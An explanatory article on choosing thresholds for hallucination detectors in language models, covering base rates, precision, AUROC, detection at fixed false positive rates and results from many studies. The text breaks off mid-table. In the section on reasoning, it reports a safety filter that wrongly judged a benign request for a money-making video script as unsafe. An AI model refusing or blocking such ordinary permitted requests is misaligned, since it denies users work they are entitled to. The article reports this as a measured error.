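# Setting thresholds for hallucination detectors: false positives, abstention and user trust

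## What does a hallucination detector decide, and what does its threshold do?

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, sometimes produce hallucinations, which are fluent passages that are false or unsupported by the documents supplied to the model. A hallucination detector gives a piece of generated text a detector score, and a higher score means the text is more likely to be a hallucination. Someone chooses a threshold, and the software flags every text that scores above it. Lowering the threshold catches more hallucinations but also flags more correct text.

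### Two meanings of "hallucination"

In early work on machine translation, a hallucination was a translation unrelated to the original sentence. Summarisation researchers used the word similarly, for any part of a summary that the document does not support, even if that part is true. Later, as models answered more questions without a document, the word also came to mean statements that are false about the world. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025) trace this history in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* and give an example in which the two meanings lead to different verdicts. A model receives a passage placing Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street, and a user asks where Holmes lives. The reply that Holmes is a fictional character with no real address is true but contradicts the passage. The passage supports the reply "221B Baker Street", but that reply is false because no such man ever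 lived there.

*The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) turns the two meanings into exact rules for question answering with short reference answers. Under the faithfulness rule, an answer is a hallucination if at least one of its claims lacks support in the reference. Under the factual-correctness rule, it is a hallucination only if a claim contradicts the reference or a specific detail, such as a date, name or number, is false. The rules give different labels when an answer adds something true that is not in the reference. Suppose the question asks for the capital of Australia, the reference is "Canberra", and the model correctly adds that parliament moved there in 1927. A detector that flags this answer is right under the faithfulness rule but wrong under the factual-correctness rule.

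Whether a detector should check support or truth depends on its use. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software fetches documents and passes them to the model with the question, and the user expects an answer drawn from those documents. *Sentence-Level Context Sensitivity as a Training-Free Detector of Unsupported Content* (2026) therefore measures whether the answer is supported, not whether it is true. *HalluLens* (2025), a set of tests for language models, goes further by treating hallucination as a conflict with the prompt or the training data, and factual accuracy as a separate subject.

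### Where the score comes from

One family of detectors uses the probabilities that a language model assigns to each possible next token (a word or part of a word) as it writes. *SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) illustrates the idea with two names. After "Lionel Messi is a", most of the probability falls on "footballer", because the name is frequent in the training text. After "John Smith is a", the probability spreads over many professions, and whichever one the model prints is likely to be wrong. A common score is the average of −log *p* over the tokens of a sentence. A token with probability 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the sum, and one with probability 0.05 adds about 3. However, *When Does Uncertainty Measure RAG Hallucination Risk?* (Ansari and Agrahari, 2026) found that when the search step returns poor documents, a model can answer from its training instead and give high probability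 to claims that the documents do not support.

A detector can also run the same question through the model several times, with some randomness switched on, and measure how much the answers disagree. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) groups the answers by meaning, putting two answers together if each implies the other, and then computes the entropy −Σ *p* log *p*, where *p* is each group's share of the answers. The score is 0 if ten answers all have the same meaning and 0.69 if they split evenly between two meanings. The method produced a false positive when the model correctly answered 1 October 1998 to a question about the launch of the broadcaster BSkyB's digital service. Some samples gave the full date and others only the year, and the software counted these as different meanings. The detector misses errors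 that the model repeats every time, such as a common misconception, because they score low.

A third approach is to train a classifier to compare text with a source. *MiniCheck* (2024) is a small model that takes a document and a claim and returns a number. By default, it counts the claim as supported if the number exceeds 0.5. Higher numbers indicate support, so the scale must be reversed to give a hallucination score. How well this approach works depends on how much the source contains. Valjakka and colleagues ran a similar classifier with short reference answers as the only source, and it flagged 155 of the 166 Llama-3-8B answers that a human annotator had marked as correct.

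Finally, developers can ask a language model to act as judge. OpenAI's *Hallucination Detection*, a ready-made check, has a model compare an answer with a collection of reference documents and report a confidence between 0 and 1. The documentation suggests a threshold of 0.7, which developers can raise towards 0.8 or 0.9 to avoid borderline flags or lower towards 0.6 to catch subtler errors. Cherif (2026) points out in *HalluScan* that a judge can itself hallucinate. Its verdicts also depend on the wording of its instructions. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 flagged 127 of 186 correct answers by the model Gemma-2-9B when Valjakka and colleagues told it to look for support in the reference, but only 16 when they told it to look for factual errors. The change in instructions affected Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 much less, reducing its false positives on the same answers from 29 to 13.

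### Ten answers and a threshold

Suppose a detector has scored ten answers and a fact-checker has established which are hallucinations. The scores below are invented, and the threshold is 0.50.

| Answer | Score | Fact-checker's finding | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | hallucination | hit |
| B | 0.85 | hallucination | hit |
| C | 0.75 | correct | false positive |
| D | 0.65 | hallucination | hit |
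| E | 0.55 | correct | false positive |
| F | 0.45 | correct | correct pass |
| G | 0.35 | hallucination | miss |
| H | 0.25 | correct | correct pass |
| I | 0.15 | correct | correct pass |
| J | 0.05 | correct | correct pass |

Each answer has one of four outcomes. A hit is a flagged hallucination, a miss is an unflagged hallucination, a false positive is flagged correct text, and a correct pass is unflagged correct text.

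The *base rate* is the share of all items that are hallucinations, here 4 of 10, or 40%. It describes the text before any flagging, so the threshold does not affect it. The *detection rate*, which many papers call recall or the true positive rate, is the share of hallucinations that the detector flags (3 of 4, or 75%). The *false positive rate* is the share of correct answers that it flags (2 of 6, or 33%). *Precision* is the share of flags that mark real hallucinations (3 of 5, or 60%). The last two are easy to confuse, but the false positive rate is divided by the number of correct answers and precision by the number of flags. Precision also falls when the base rate is lower.

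Moving the threshold gives new counts from the same scores:

| Threshold | Hits | Misses | False positives | Correct passes | Detection rate | False positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 6 | 50% | 0% | 100% |
| 0.50 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 75% | 33% | 60% |
| 0.30 | 4 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 100% | 50% | 57% |

Each row is an *operating point*, the pair of detection rate and false positive rate that a threshold produces. Choosing a row means deciding which errors to accept. Answer C is correct but has a higher score than the hallucination G, so any threshold low enough to flag G also flags C. Only a better detector could score G above C.

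### The ROC curve and AUROC

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows all of a detector's operating points, with the false positive rate on the horizontal axis and the detection rate on the vertical axis. The curve starts at the bottom left, where the threshold is above every score and the detector flags nothing, and climbs to the top right, where it flags everything. A detector that assigned scores at random would follow the diagonal on average. A good detector's curve rises steeply at the left because it catches many hallucinations before it flags much correct text.

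The area under this curve, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen hallucination scores higher than a randomly chosen correct text. The ten answers make 4 × 6 = 24 such pairs. A and B each outscore all six correct answers, D outscores five and G three, which makes 20 of 24, or 0.83. A value of 1 means a perfect ordering and 0.5 means the scores carry no information. Below 0.5, hallucinations tend to score lower than correct answers, which Cherif found for three of six detection methods in tests on small language models.

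AUROC summarizes performance across all possible thresholds, so a good value doesn't guarantee good results at the threshold in use. *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) gives an example. Its detector checked 6,921 claims from RAG answers and summaries. Of these, 1,206 overlapped a passage that human annotators had marked as a hallucination because it conflicted with the source or lacked support there. The AUROC was a respectable 0.881. At a threshold of 0.50, the detector flagged 2,584 claims, of which 1,035 were hits and 1,549 were false positives. The detection rate was 86% and the false positive rate was 27%, but the precision, the share of flags that were hits, was only 40%. The counts are approximate because the software split the text into claims itself and then had to match them to the annotators' markings.

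A detector's AUROC also depends on the model and task. In tests by Farquhar and colleagues, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790 over 30 combinations of task and model, against 0.691 for an entropy computed from token probabilities without grouping answers by meaning. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (Agnimo, Korba and colleagues, 2026) compared 46 scores based on model uncertainty, across four tasks and three models, and found none that was reliable throughout. For one model working from supplied documents, counting the tokens in the answer gave an AUROC of 0.75, better than any of the 46, partly because longer answers contained hallucinations more often. *Does the Ranking Hold?* (Mittal and Mittal, 2026) tested four detectors on the same 200 trivia questions with two small models. Semantic entropy came last on one model and first on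 the other, but each model got no more than a dozen questions right, so the margins of error overlap and the reversal may be chance. Anyone adopting a detector still has reason to measure it again on their own model and text.

### What gets a flag

The ten answers above each received a single score, but a detector can also judge single words, claims or sentences. *SPANUQ* (Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with a sentence stating that Marie Curie was a Polish physicist who won the Nobel Prize in 1901. Her physics prize came in 1903. One score for the whole sentence, 0.52 in this example, mixes the true parts with the false one and doesn't show where the error is. Scores for single tokens are hard to interpret, and "physicist" gets a middling one only because it is less predictable. Scores for short spans of meaning single out the date, with 0.81 for "1901" compared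 with 0.08 for "Polish physicist" and 0.12 for "the Nobel Prize".

The unit also changes what a false positive rate means, so a rate per claim is not comparable with a rate per answer. Short biographies of 110 to 150 words contain 26 to 41 separate facts, according to figures that *MiniCheck* cites. If a detector wrongly flags 2% of correct claims, and its errors are independent of one another, an entirely correct answer with 30 claims has a 45% chance of getting at least one false flag.

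### What follows a flag

The mildest response is to highlight the suspect words and leave the judgement to the reader. In *HILL*, Leiser, Knaeble and colleagues (2024) built an interface for ChatGPT that does this. A product can also attach a warning to the whole answer, send the text to a human checker, or have a model rewrite it. Rewriting needs no human reader, so nobody sees the effect of false positives. In the repair study above, every flagged claim was repaired, including the 1,549 without a marked hallucination. The strongest response is to withhold the answer.

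Withholding is one form of abstention, a term with two distinct senses. The *answering system* abstains when it gives no answer, either because the model outputs "I don't know" or because a detector's flag blocks the reply. Models often fail to abstain on their own. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, told it to reply only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates in three attempts. The *detector* abstains when it returns "uncertain" instead of a verdict on existing text. Many detectors can't do this. One version of SelfCheckGPT, for example, scores an undecided comparison as 0.5, and the threshold then turns that score into a flag or a pass like any other. In both senses, *coverage* is the share of items on which the system does not abstain, so a chatbot that answers 80 of 100 questions has a coverage of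 80%.

When a flag reaches a person, its effect depends on what that person does next. Researchers use questionnaires to measure *trust*, which is a person's stated attitude to a system. They measure *reliance* by observing whether the person adopts the output, checks it or rejects it. Reliance doesn't always match trust. A lawyer may rate a system as trustworthy and still look up every citation, and a student may copy an answer from a system they distrust when short of time. Following incorrect output is called overreliance. Leiser and colleagues describe the aim as appropriate reliance, in which people follow output only when it is correct. A false positive can therefore do harm even where trust stays high, if it leads a reader to reject a correct answer.

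## Why are most flags wrong when hallucinations are rare?

When hallucinations are rare, almost all the text a detector checks is correct. Even if the detector wrongly flags only a small percentage of that correct text, these false positives can outnumber the hallucinations it finds. Most flags are then wrong, even if the same detector did well on a test set with many hallucinations.

### Flags in 10,000 answers

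Suppose a chatbot gives 10,000 answers and the base rate is 2%, so 200 answers are hallucinations and 9,800 are correct. A detector with a detection rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 5% flags 160 of the hallucinations and 490 of the correct answers. Of its 650 flags, 160 are right, a precision of about 25%.

If users ask harder questions and the base rate rises to 20%, the same detector flags 1,600 of 2,000 hallucinations and 400 of 8,000 correct answers. Its precision is now 80%, although its detection rate and false positive rate are unchanged.

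To get a general formula, write π for the base rate, D for the detection rate and F for the false positive rate. Hits make up a share πD of all answers, and false positives make up a share (1 − π)F. Precision is hits divided by all flags:

precision = πD / (πD + (1 − π)F)

The precision of a flag follows from Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability given new evidence. The table below gives the precision for a detection rate of 80% and three false positive rates.

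| Base rate | F = 5% | F = 1% | F = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80% | 95% | 99.5% |
| 5% | 46% | 81% | 98% |
| 2% | 25% | 62% | 94% |
| 0.5% | 7% | 29% | 80% |

The ratio of hits to false positives is π/(1 − π) × D/F. At a base rate of 2%, there is 1 hallucination for every 49 correct answers. With D at 80% and F at 5%, D/F is 16, so there are 16 hits for every 49 false positives. Most flags are right only if F is below D × π/(1 − π), which is 1.6% in this example. Even a detector that caught every hallucination would need a false positive rate below about 2%. As a rule of thumb, most flags are wrong when the false positive rate is higher than the base rate.

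Cutting false positives therefore raises precision more than catching the last few hallucinations does. In the 2% example, raising the detection rate from 80% to 100% increases precision from 25% to 29%, while halving the false positive rate increases it to 40%. A higher threshold usually lowers both the detection rate and the false positive rate, and precision improves only if the false positive rate falls by a larger proportion than the detection rate.

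The same arithmetic applies when a language model searches for rare events. In *Small hallucinations, big problems*, the epidemiologist Kucharski imagines software agents that check each day's news for an event that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of having happened. He assumes the agents are wrong 1% of the time, whether or not the event happened. They would report the event correctly on 0.099% of days and falsely on 0.999%, so about ten of every eleven reports would be false.

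### Reworking a published precision

Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness Is a Direction*, built a detector from a model's hidden states, the numbers the model computes internally as it processes text. Using fifty questions with known answers, they averaged the difference between the hidden states for right and wrong answers. This average gives a direction, and the detector scores a new answer by how far its hidden state lies along that direction. A low score suggests a wrong answer, so the detector flags every answer that scores below the threshold.

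They tested it on 1,999 pairs of a question and a candidate answer from ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice science exam. Three of the four candidates for each question are wrong, so 1,499 pairs counted as hallucinations. At a threshold of zero, the detection rate was 56.9%, the false positive rate 29.7% and the precision 85.2%. The researchers calculated these figures from smooth curves fitted to the scores, not by counting directly.

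The precision of 85.2% is only about 10 points higher than the 75% that flagging every pair would have given. At a base rate of 2%, the same detection and false positive rates would produce 114 hits and 2,911 false positives in 10,000 answers, a precision of about 3.8%. A stricter threshold helps only a little. The strictest one that Armstrong and colleagues list has a detection rate of 30.7% and a false positive rate of 10.5%. Its precision is 89.7% on the exam but would be about 5.6% at a 2% base rate.

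These calculations assume that both rates carry over to the new text. Changing only the proportion of right and wrong answers would not affect the rates, because each is calculated within just one of those groups, but in practice the text changes too. The wrong answers on the exam were options supplied with the questions, and a chatbot's own errors may be easier or harder to spot. Armstrong and colleagues also used their scores to choose among five free-form answers that a model had written to trivia questions. The chosen answers were correct 35.3% of the time, slightly less than the 36.0% for the model's default answer. Armstrong and colleagues attribute this failure to the different format of the answers, which suggests that 3.8% could be optimistic for a chatbot.

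### Peer reviews with 20 hallucinations

Few studies test detectors on material with a naturally low base rate, because someone has to read a lot of correct text to find a few errors. *HalluPeer* (Lin, Yao and colleagues, 2026) does so with reviews of scientific papers. It counts a claim in a review as a hallucination if the reviewed paper contradicts it or does not support it. Two experts checked 1,161 reviews from the 2024 NeurIPS machine-learning conference against the papers, without seeing any detector's output, and found 20 with hallucinations, a base rate of 1.7%. People wrote these reviews, so the test measures how detectors perform when errors are rare, but not how often language models make errors.

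The precision figures below follow from the published counts. "Fine-tuned" means the researchers trained the model further on reviews in which a language model had planted errors.

| Detector | Hallucinations caught (of 20) | False positives (of 1,141) | Flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 17 | 3 | 20 | 85% |
| Qwen3-32B, fine-tuned | 20 | 252 | 272 | 7.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned | 16 | 264 | 280 | 5.7% |
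| Qwen3-32B | 19 | 337 | 356 | 5.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 20 | 376 | 396 | 5.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 14 | 388 | 402 | 3.5% |

The fine-tuned Qwen3-32B caught every hallucination, but about 13 in 14 of its flags were wrong. Claude Opus 4.7 missed three hallucinations, but most of its flags were right because its false positive rate was 0.3%. Accurate flagging is therefore possible when hallucinations are rare, but it requires a false positive rate far below those of the other five detectors.

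With only 20 positives, all these estimates are rough. Claude's precision and detection rate are both 17 out of 20, with a 95% confidence interval of 62% to 97%. The fine-tuned Qwen3-32B's perfect detection rate is compatible with a true rate as low as 83%. A few mistakes by the experts would also change the estimates. If Claude's three false positives were real hallucinations that both experts had missed, its precision would be 100%.

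The fine-tuned Qwen3-32B had done much better on artificial data, with a precision of 87% and a detection rate of 85% on NeurIPS reviews with planted errors. About half of those reviews contained errors, which implies a false positive rate of about 13%. At a base rate of 1.7%, those detection and false positive rates would give a precision of about 10%, so the base rate alone explains most of the fall from 87% to 7.4%. The false positive rate was also higher on the authentic reviews, at 22%. Some false positives occurred because reviewers quoted exaggerated claims from the papers and the detector attributed those claims to the reviewers.

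A further check gave a similar result. Lin and colleagues ran their detector on 13,803 NeurIPS reviews and inspected 200 consecutive flags. They confirmed 11 (5.5%) as hallucinations.

Low precision can still be useful for screening. Someone who reads all 1,161 reviews finds one hallucination per 58 reviews, compared with one per 14 among the 272 flagged by the fine-tuned Qwen3-32B. Lin and colleagues suggest passing the flagged reviews to a person or a stronger model. This second check has a base rate of 7.4% instead of 1.7%, which improves its precision as long as it doesn't repeat the first model's mistakes.

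### Many claims in one answer

If a detector wrongly flags a share *f* of correct claims, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false flag in an answer with *n* claims, all correct, is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*. For 30 claims and a false positive rate of 1%, this is 1 − 0.99^30, or 26%. To keep this chance at 1%, the detector would have to wrongly flag only about one correct claim in 3,000.

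Independence is a strong assumption. Claims in the same answer often depend on the same source document and concern the same subject, so if a detector misjudges one, it is more likely to misjudge the others. This correlation doesn't change the average number of false flags, which is 0.3 per answer in the example, but it concentrates them in fewer answers. Suppose the detector makes mistakes only on a difficult tenth of answers, where it wrongly flags 10% of claims. The overall rate is still 1% of claims, but only 9.6% of faultless answers get a false flag, and most of those get several. In the extreme case, where the detector flags either every claim in an answer or none, the share falls to 1%.

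Readers might see one false flag in a quarter of faultless answers, or several in each of a few. A product team can't tell which from the false-positive rate per claim. It has to count how many faultless answers receive at least one flag.

False positives also accumulate when a detector checks the same answer repeatedly. *The Detectability Gap* (2026) describes a detector for LLaDA, a language model that fills in its answer over many steps instead of writing from left to right. The detector checks the unfinished text at 31 points, and the researchers set its threshold so that at most 30% of correct answers would be flagged at one or more of these points. It caught between 66% and 88% of hallucinations on three question-answering datasets. If the 31 checks were independent, each could flag only about 1.1% of correct answers to stay within the 30% limit. Successive checks cover much of the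 same text, so their errors are probably correlated and each check can be somewhat less strict. Even if the detector caught 88% of hallucinations, a 30% false positive rate would mean that only about 6% of flagged answers were hallucinations when 2% of all answers were.

### How often current models hallucinate

The base rate of hallucinations depends on the model, the questions, the definition of an error and the unit counted, such as a claim or a whole answer. OpenAI publishes some of the few figures based on everyday use. For GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, it used prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations and had a language model with web access check the answers for factual errors. According to the news site Aigazine, about 0.8% of the claims made by the Thinking version, which reasons before it answers, were incorrect, and 5.8% of its answers contained at least one major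 error. An earlier OpenAI chart, *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, covers GPT-5, released in August 2025.

| Text | Unit | What counts as an error | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT answers, GPT-5.2 Thinking | claim | factual error | 0.8% |
| ChatGPT answers, GPT-5.2 Thinking | answer | at least one major factual error | 5.8% |
| ChatGPT answers with browsing, GPT-5 Thinking | claim | incorrect claim | 4.5% |
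| ChatGPT answers with browsing, GPT-5 Thinking | answer | at least one major incorrect claim | 4.8% |
| Summaries of short documents, best models in 2025 | summary | hallucination | just under 1% |
| NeurIPS 2024 reviews, written by people | review | claim that the paper contradicts or does not support | 1.7% |

Kucharski takes the summarisation figure from a public leaderboard, where models summarise a thousand short documents. The figure may not apply to longer or more specialised material, such as clinical notes.

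OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.2* notes that most answers contain several claims, so hallucination rates are usually higher per answer than per claim. For GPT-5.2 Thinking, the base rate is 0.8% for claims and 5.8% for answers. A detector with a detection rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 1% would therefore have a precision of 39% on claims and 83% on answers. This does not make whole answers easier to judge, because it would be hard to keep the false positive rate per answer at 1% with a detector that checks each claim.

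Errors may also cluster in particular answers. GPT-5 Thinking averaged 7.2 correct claims per answer, and 4.5% of its claims were incorrect, which implies about 7.5 claims per answer. If errors fell on claims independently, about 29% of answers would contain at least one. OpenAI found major errors in only 4.8% of answers. That figure leaves out minor errors, which explains part of the gap, so we can't tell from the chart how much is due to clustering.

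Published error rates can differ widely for what is nominally the same model. In the later comparison, Aigazine reports that GPT-5 Thinking made errors in 1.1% of claims and 7.3% of answers, while the original chart shows 4.5% and 4.8%. Differences in the prompts, the grading or the version of the model could explain why the rate per claim is lower but the rate per answer is higher. Someone choosing a threshold should therefore measure the base rate on their own text instead of using a published one.

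Most of OpenAI's figures from 2026 are of little use as base rates, partly because some give only relative changes. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.4 doubles down on safety as competition heats up*, on prompts where users had reported factual errors, GPT-5.4's claims were 33% less likely to be false than GPT-5.2's, and its answers were 18% less likely to contain any error. The improvement looks smaller per answer because an answer with several false claims still counts as wrong after the model corrects one of them. Peters's *OpenAI says GPT-5.5 Instant reduces ChatGPT hallucinations by over 50%* reports that the model made 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on questions about medicine, law and finance.

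Other figures come from deliberately difficult material. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a report on pre-release tests, measures factual errors in conversations that users had flagged. OpenAI expects error rates in these conversations to be much higher than in ordinary use.

As models hallucinate less, precision falls unless detectors improve too. In the example with a detection rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 5%, halving the base rate from 2% to 1% lowers precision from 25% to 14%. Users of the better model see fewer hallucinations and almost the same number of false positives.

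### Errors in the measured base rate

Base rates often come from automated graders, which have false positives of their own. If the true base rate is π and a grader has detection rate D and false positive rate F, the share of text it marks as wrong is *q* = πD + (1 − π)F. Solving for the true base rate gives π = (*q* − F) / (D − F).

Suppose a grader marks 0.8% of claims as wrong and catches 80% of real errors. If it never marks a correct claim as wrong, the true error rate is 1.0%. If it wrongly marks 0.5% of correct claims, the true error rate is only about 0.4%. At a false positive rate of 0.8%, every error it reports could be spurious. These rates are invented, but they show that a grader must be extremely accurate to measure rare errors. For the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), for example, OpenAI replayed past ChatGPT conversations with the new model and had a judge model look for fabricated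 facts. The card describes the rate as "very low" and adds that this judge is known to have lower precision.

Human checking avoids some of these errors only if people also examine text that the detector passed. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026), experts confirmed 59 hallucinations among claims that the software had flagged. This audit covered only questions with at least one flag, so the researchers could not use it to estimate how many hallucinations the software had missed in other questions. They had an expert check 100 claims that the software had accepted to address this.

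A judge model had disputed 11% of the claims in that sample of 100, but only 3.7% (11 of 300) of the accepted claims it represented. The researchers therefore calculated the error rate separately for disputed and other claims, then weighted each rate by that group's share of the 300. Pooling the 100 claims would have overstated the error rate roughly threefold. The same problem affects any team that estimates its base rate from suspicious cases.

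### Hallucinations in benchmarks

Detector benchmarks usually contain far more hallucinations than everyday text. The share was 75% in the test by Armstrong and colleagues, about 50% in the artificial reviews in *HalluPeer*, and 17% among the claims in *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. Researchers have good reason to include many errors, since a test with 1,000 answers and a base rate of 0.5% would contain only about five hallucinations. But the precision they report then applies only to text with the same share of hallucinations.

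Tests of the models themselves can be just as unrepresentative. Kalai and colleagues report that on SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions, GPT-5-thinking-mini gave wrong answers to 26% of the questions and declined to answer 52%. The older o4-mini gave wrong answers to 75% and declined 1%. A detector would check only the answers that the models gave, and 54% of those were wrong for GPT-5-thinking-mini and 76% for o4-mini.

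Readers can correct a published precision for a different base rate if they know the detection rate and the share of hallucinations in the test. Writing P for the published precision and π for that share, the false positive rate is:

F = D × (1 − P)/P × π/(1 − π)

They can then put D, F and their own base rate into the precision formula. If the repair study's 86% detection rate and 27% false positive rate held for claims with a base rate of 0.8%, the figure for GPT-5.2 Thinking, only about 2.5% of the detector's flags would be right.

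## How many hallucinations do detectors still catch when false positives are kept rare?

In *Reasoning's Razor*, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2026) tested ten language models as hallucination detectors, allowing each to flag at most 1% of correct answers. The best single model caught 56% of the hallucinations, and on some kinds of question even the stronger models caught fewer than one in ten. Accuracy and other headline measures barely reflect these low detection rates, because they depend little on the high-threshold end of the ROC curve, where false positives are rare.

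### Accuracy, F1 and AUROC

Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are right. If 2% of answers are hallucinations, a detector that never flags anything is 98% accurate. A test set with many hallucinations avoids that problem but gives false positives too little weight. If half the answers are hallucinations, a 10% false positive rate lowers accuracy by only five points, although in everyday text it would produce far more false flags than hits.

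F1 combines precision P and detection rate D in the formula 2PD/(P + D). Like precision, it depends on the base rate, so a test set full of hallucinations gives misleadingly high scores to detectors that flag too much. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tested how well language models spot faulty references in a set where 54% were faulty. DeepSeek-V3.2 had an F1 of 0.73 and Gemini 2.5 Pro only 0.63, but DeepSeek-V3.2 wrongly flagged 70% of the valid references and Gemini 2.5 Pro 5%. Flagging every reference would have given an F1 of 0.70.

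AUROC averages the detection rate over all false positive rates from 0% to 100%, so the range below 1% contributes at most 0.01 to the score. A detector that caught no hallucinations at false positive rates below 1%, and all of them at higher rates, would still have an AUROC of 0.99.

The *detection rate at a fixed false positive rate*, which papers often write as TPR@FPR=0.01, is a better measure when hallucinations are rare. With 1,000 correct answers in the test set, researchers set the threshold at the eleventh-highest score among them, so that ten (1%) score above it, and then calculate the share of hallucinations that also score above it. A detector that catches half of the hallucinations at a 1% false positive rate has a precision of about 51% when the base rate is 2%. The detection rate depends heavily on the few correct answers with the highest scores, so it is less stable than AUROC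 on a small test set.

### Reasoning before the verdict

Many recent detectors write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. Chegini and colleagues compared this with asking the same model for an immediate verdict. They used HaluBench, a collection of six datasets whose examples each have a question, a retrieved passage and an answer. An answer counts as a hallucination if the passage doesn't support it. The model had to reply PASS or FAIL, and the detector score was the probability it gave to FAIL. To get a direct verdict from models that reason by default, the researchers inserted an empty reasoning section.

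One of the detectors, Lynx-8B, is a version of Meta's Llama 3 that its developers trained further to find hallucinations. With reasoning and the default threshold of 0.5, it caught 82.9% of hallucinations and wrongly flagged 17.3% of correct answers. Once the researchers raised the threshold to hold false positives to 1%, it caught 35.4%. Without reasoning it caught 46.5% at the same false positive rate, even though its accuracy at the default threshold was 11 points lower. Chegini and colleagues found the same pattern in larger models:

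| Detector | Accuracy, with reasoning | Accuracy, direct verdict | Detection rate at 1% false positives, with reasoning | Detection rate at 1% false positives, direct verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lynx-8B | 83.0% | 71.9% | 35.4% | 46.5% |
| Lynx-70B | 86.5% | 76.4% | 52.7% | 55.9% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 83.8% | 81.7% | 32.6% | 51.0% |
| QwQ-32B | 85.8% | 81.4% | 39.2% | 51.8% |
| K2-Think | 85.7% | 83.1% | 53.3% | 54.4% |
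| DeepSeek-R1 (32B version) | 85.0% | 81.4% | 35.0% | 51.3% |

Choosing by accuracy would mean turning reasoning on for all six models, but each model catches fewer hallucinations at the strict threshold with reasoning on. The loss is small for Lynx-70B and K2-Think.

Suppose Lynx-8B checks 10,000 answers, of which 200 (2%) are hallucinations. At these rates, with reasoning and the default threshold, it would catch 166 hallucinations and produce 1,695 false positives, a precision of 9%. The strict threshold would reduce the false positives to 98, with 71 hallucinations caught with reasoning or 93 without it. Precision would rise to 42% with reasoning and 49% without it, but Lynx-8B would miss more than half of the hallucinations in both cases.

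Detection rates also vary widely between datasets. With reasoning and 1% false positives, Lynx-8B caught 57% of hallucinations on CovidQA and 44% on HaluEval, but only 7% on RAGTruth, 5% on FinanceBench and 3% on DROP, a reading test whose questions require reasoning over a paragraph. The average of 35.4% gives larger datasets more weight, and the unweighted mean of the six datasets is 23%. Allowing more false positives raises the average detection rate to 53% at 3% false positives and 60.5% at 5%.

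These results are probably somewhat optimistic for the models tested, because each dataset had its own threshold, chosen using the correct answers. A product team has to set its threshold before it sees new text. But the detectors were open models with at most 70 billion parameters, and stronger models may do better, as Claude Opus 4.7 did in the small peer-review test described earlier.

### Why reasoning produces confident errors

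Chegini and colleagues propose that reasoning pushes scores towards 0 or 1, so that mistaken verdicts look as certain as correct ones. To observe this, they stopped the model after each token of its reasoning and recorded the score it would have given. In their example, a safety filter, which they tested alongside the hallucination detectors, assessed a user's request for a script for a one-minute video about making money with AI tools. The filter initially gave a 9% probability that the request was unsafe, but this rose to 99% as its reasoning turned to vulnerable people and get-rich-quick schemes. Scores rose in a similar way when Llama-3-8B wrongly flagged correct answers from DROP and HaluEval.

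The rising scores are weak evidence by themselves, because the researchers averaged only over cases that ended as false positives, and those had to finish with a high score. Extreme scores would also do no harm if the answers stayed in the same order, since the ROC curve depends only on that order. The comparison between direct verdicts and reasoning is more convincing, because it shows that reasoning makes some correct answers score higher than hallucinations. On PubMedQA, a set of biomedical questions, QwQ-32B caught 54% of hallucinations at a 1% false positive rate with a direct verdict and 24% with reasoning.

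Reasoning doesn't always have this effect. It raised QwQ-32B's detection rate at 1% false positives from 27% to 71% on CovidQA and from 10% to 16% on FinanceBench. Chegini and colleagues attribute the CovidQA result to the model's low false positive rate there, which was 2.4% at the default threshold. Few correct answers had high scores, so the threshold did not have to rise far to reach 1%.

Some developers ask a model to state its confidence as a number from 0 to 100 instead of reading the token probabilities. This worked badly at strict thresholds. With direct verdicts on nine safety datasets, QwQ-32B caught 31% of unsafe text at 1% false positives using token probabilities, but only 10% using stated confidence. On several datasets, it caught nothing using stated confidence. This is probably because models repeat a few round numbers. If 4% of correct answers all have a stated score of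 95, any threshold will flag all of them or none. The comparison covered only safety data, but the same problem could affect any detector that reports a few round scores.

Chegini and colleagues suggest running both modes and averaging the two scores. For QwQ-32B, this raised the detection rate at 1% false positives to 58.0%, compared with 51.8% for direct verdicts alone and 39.2% for reasoning alone, and kept accuracy at 86%. The direct verdict adds little computation to a detector that already reasons, because it requires only the probabilities of the next token.

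### Invented references

Detectors also struggle with references when false positives must be rare. Kim and colleagues built a test set of 2,526 references in BibTeX, a common file format for bibliographies. Of these, 1,036 are valid and 1,490 count as hallucinations, meaning the record is fabricated or has inconsistent details. The 14 types of error range from a made-up venue to a real title with one word changed. Software produced most of the hallucinated references by altering real ones, and 108 come from documented cases. The test does not cover whether a cited paper supports the sentence that cites it.

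The main results cover 1,119 of the references. Twelve language models judged each one without searching, and a thirteenth tool checked only whether its DOI, a permanent identifier for publications, exists. The last column gives precision at an assumed base rate of 2%.

| Detector | Detection rate | False positive rate | Precision at 2% base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DOI check only | 21.8% | 4.3% | 9.4% |
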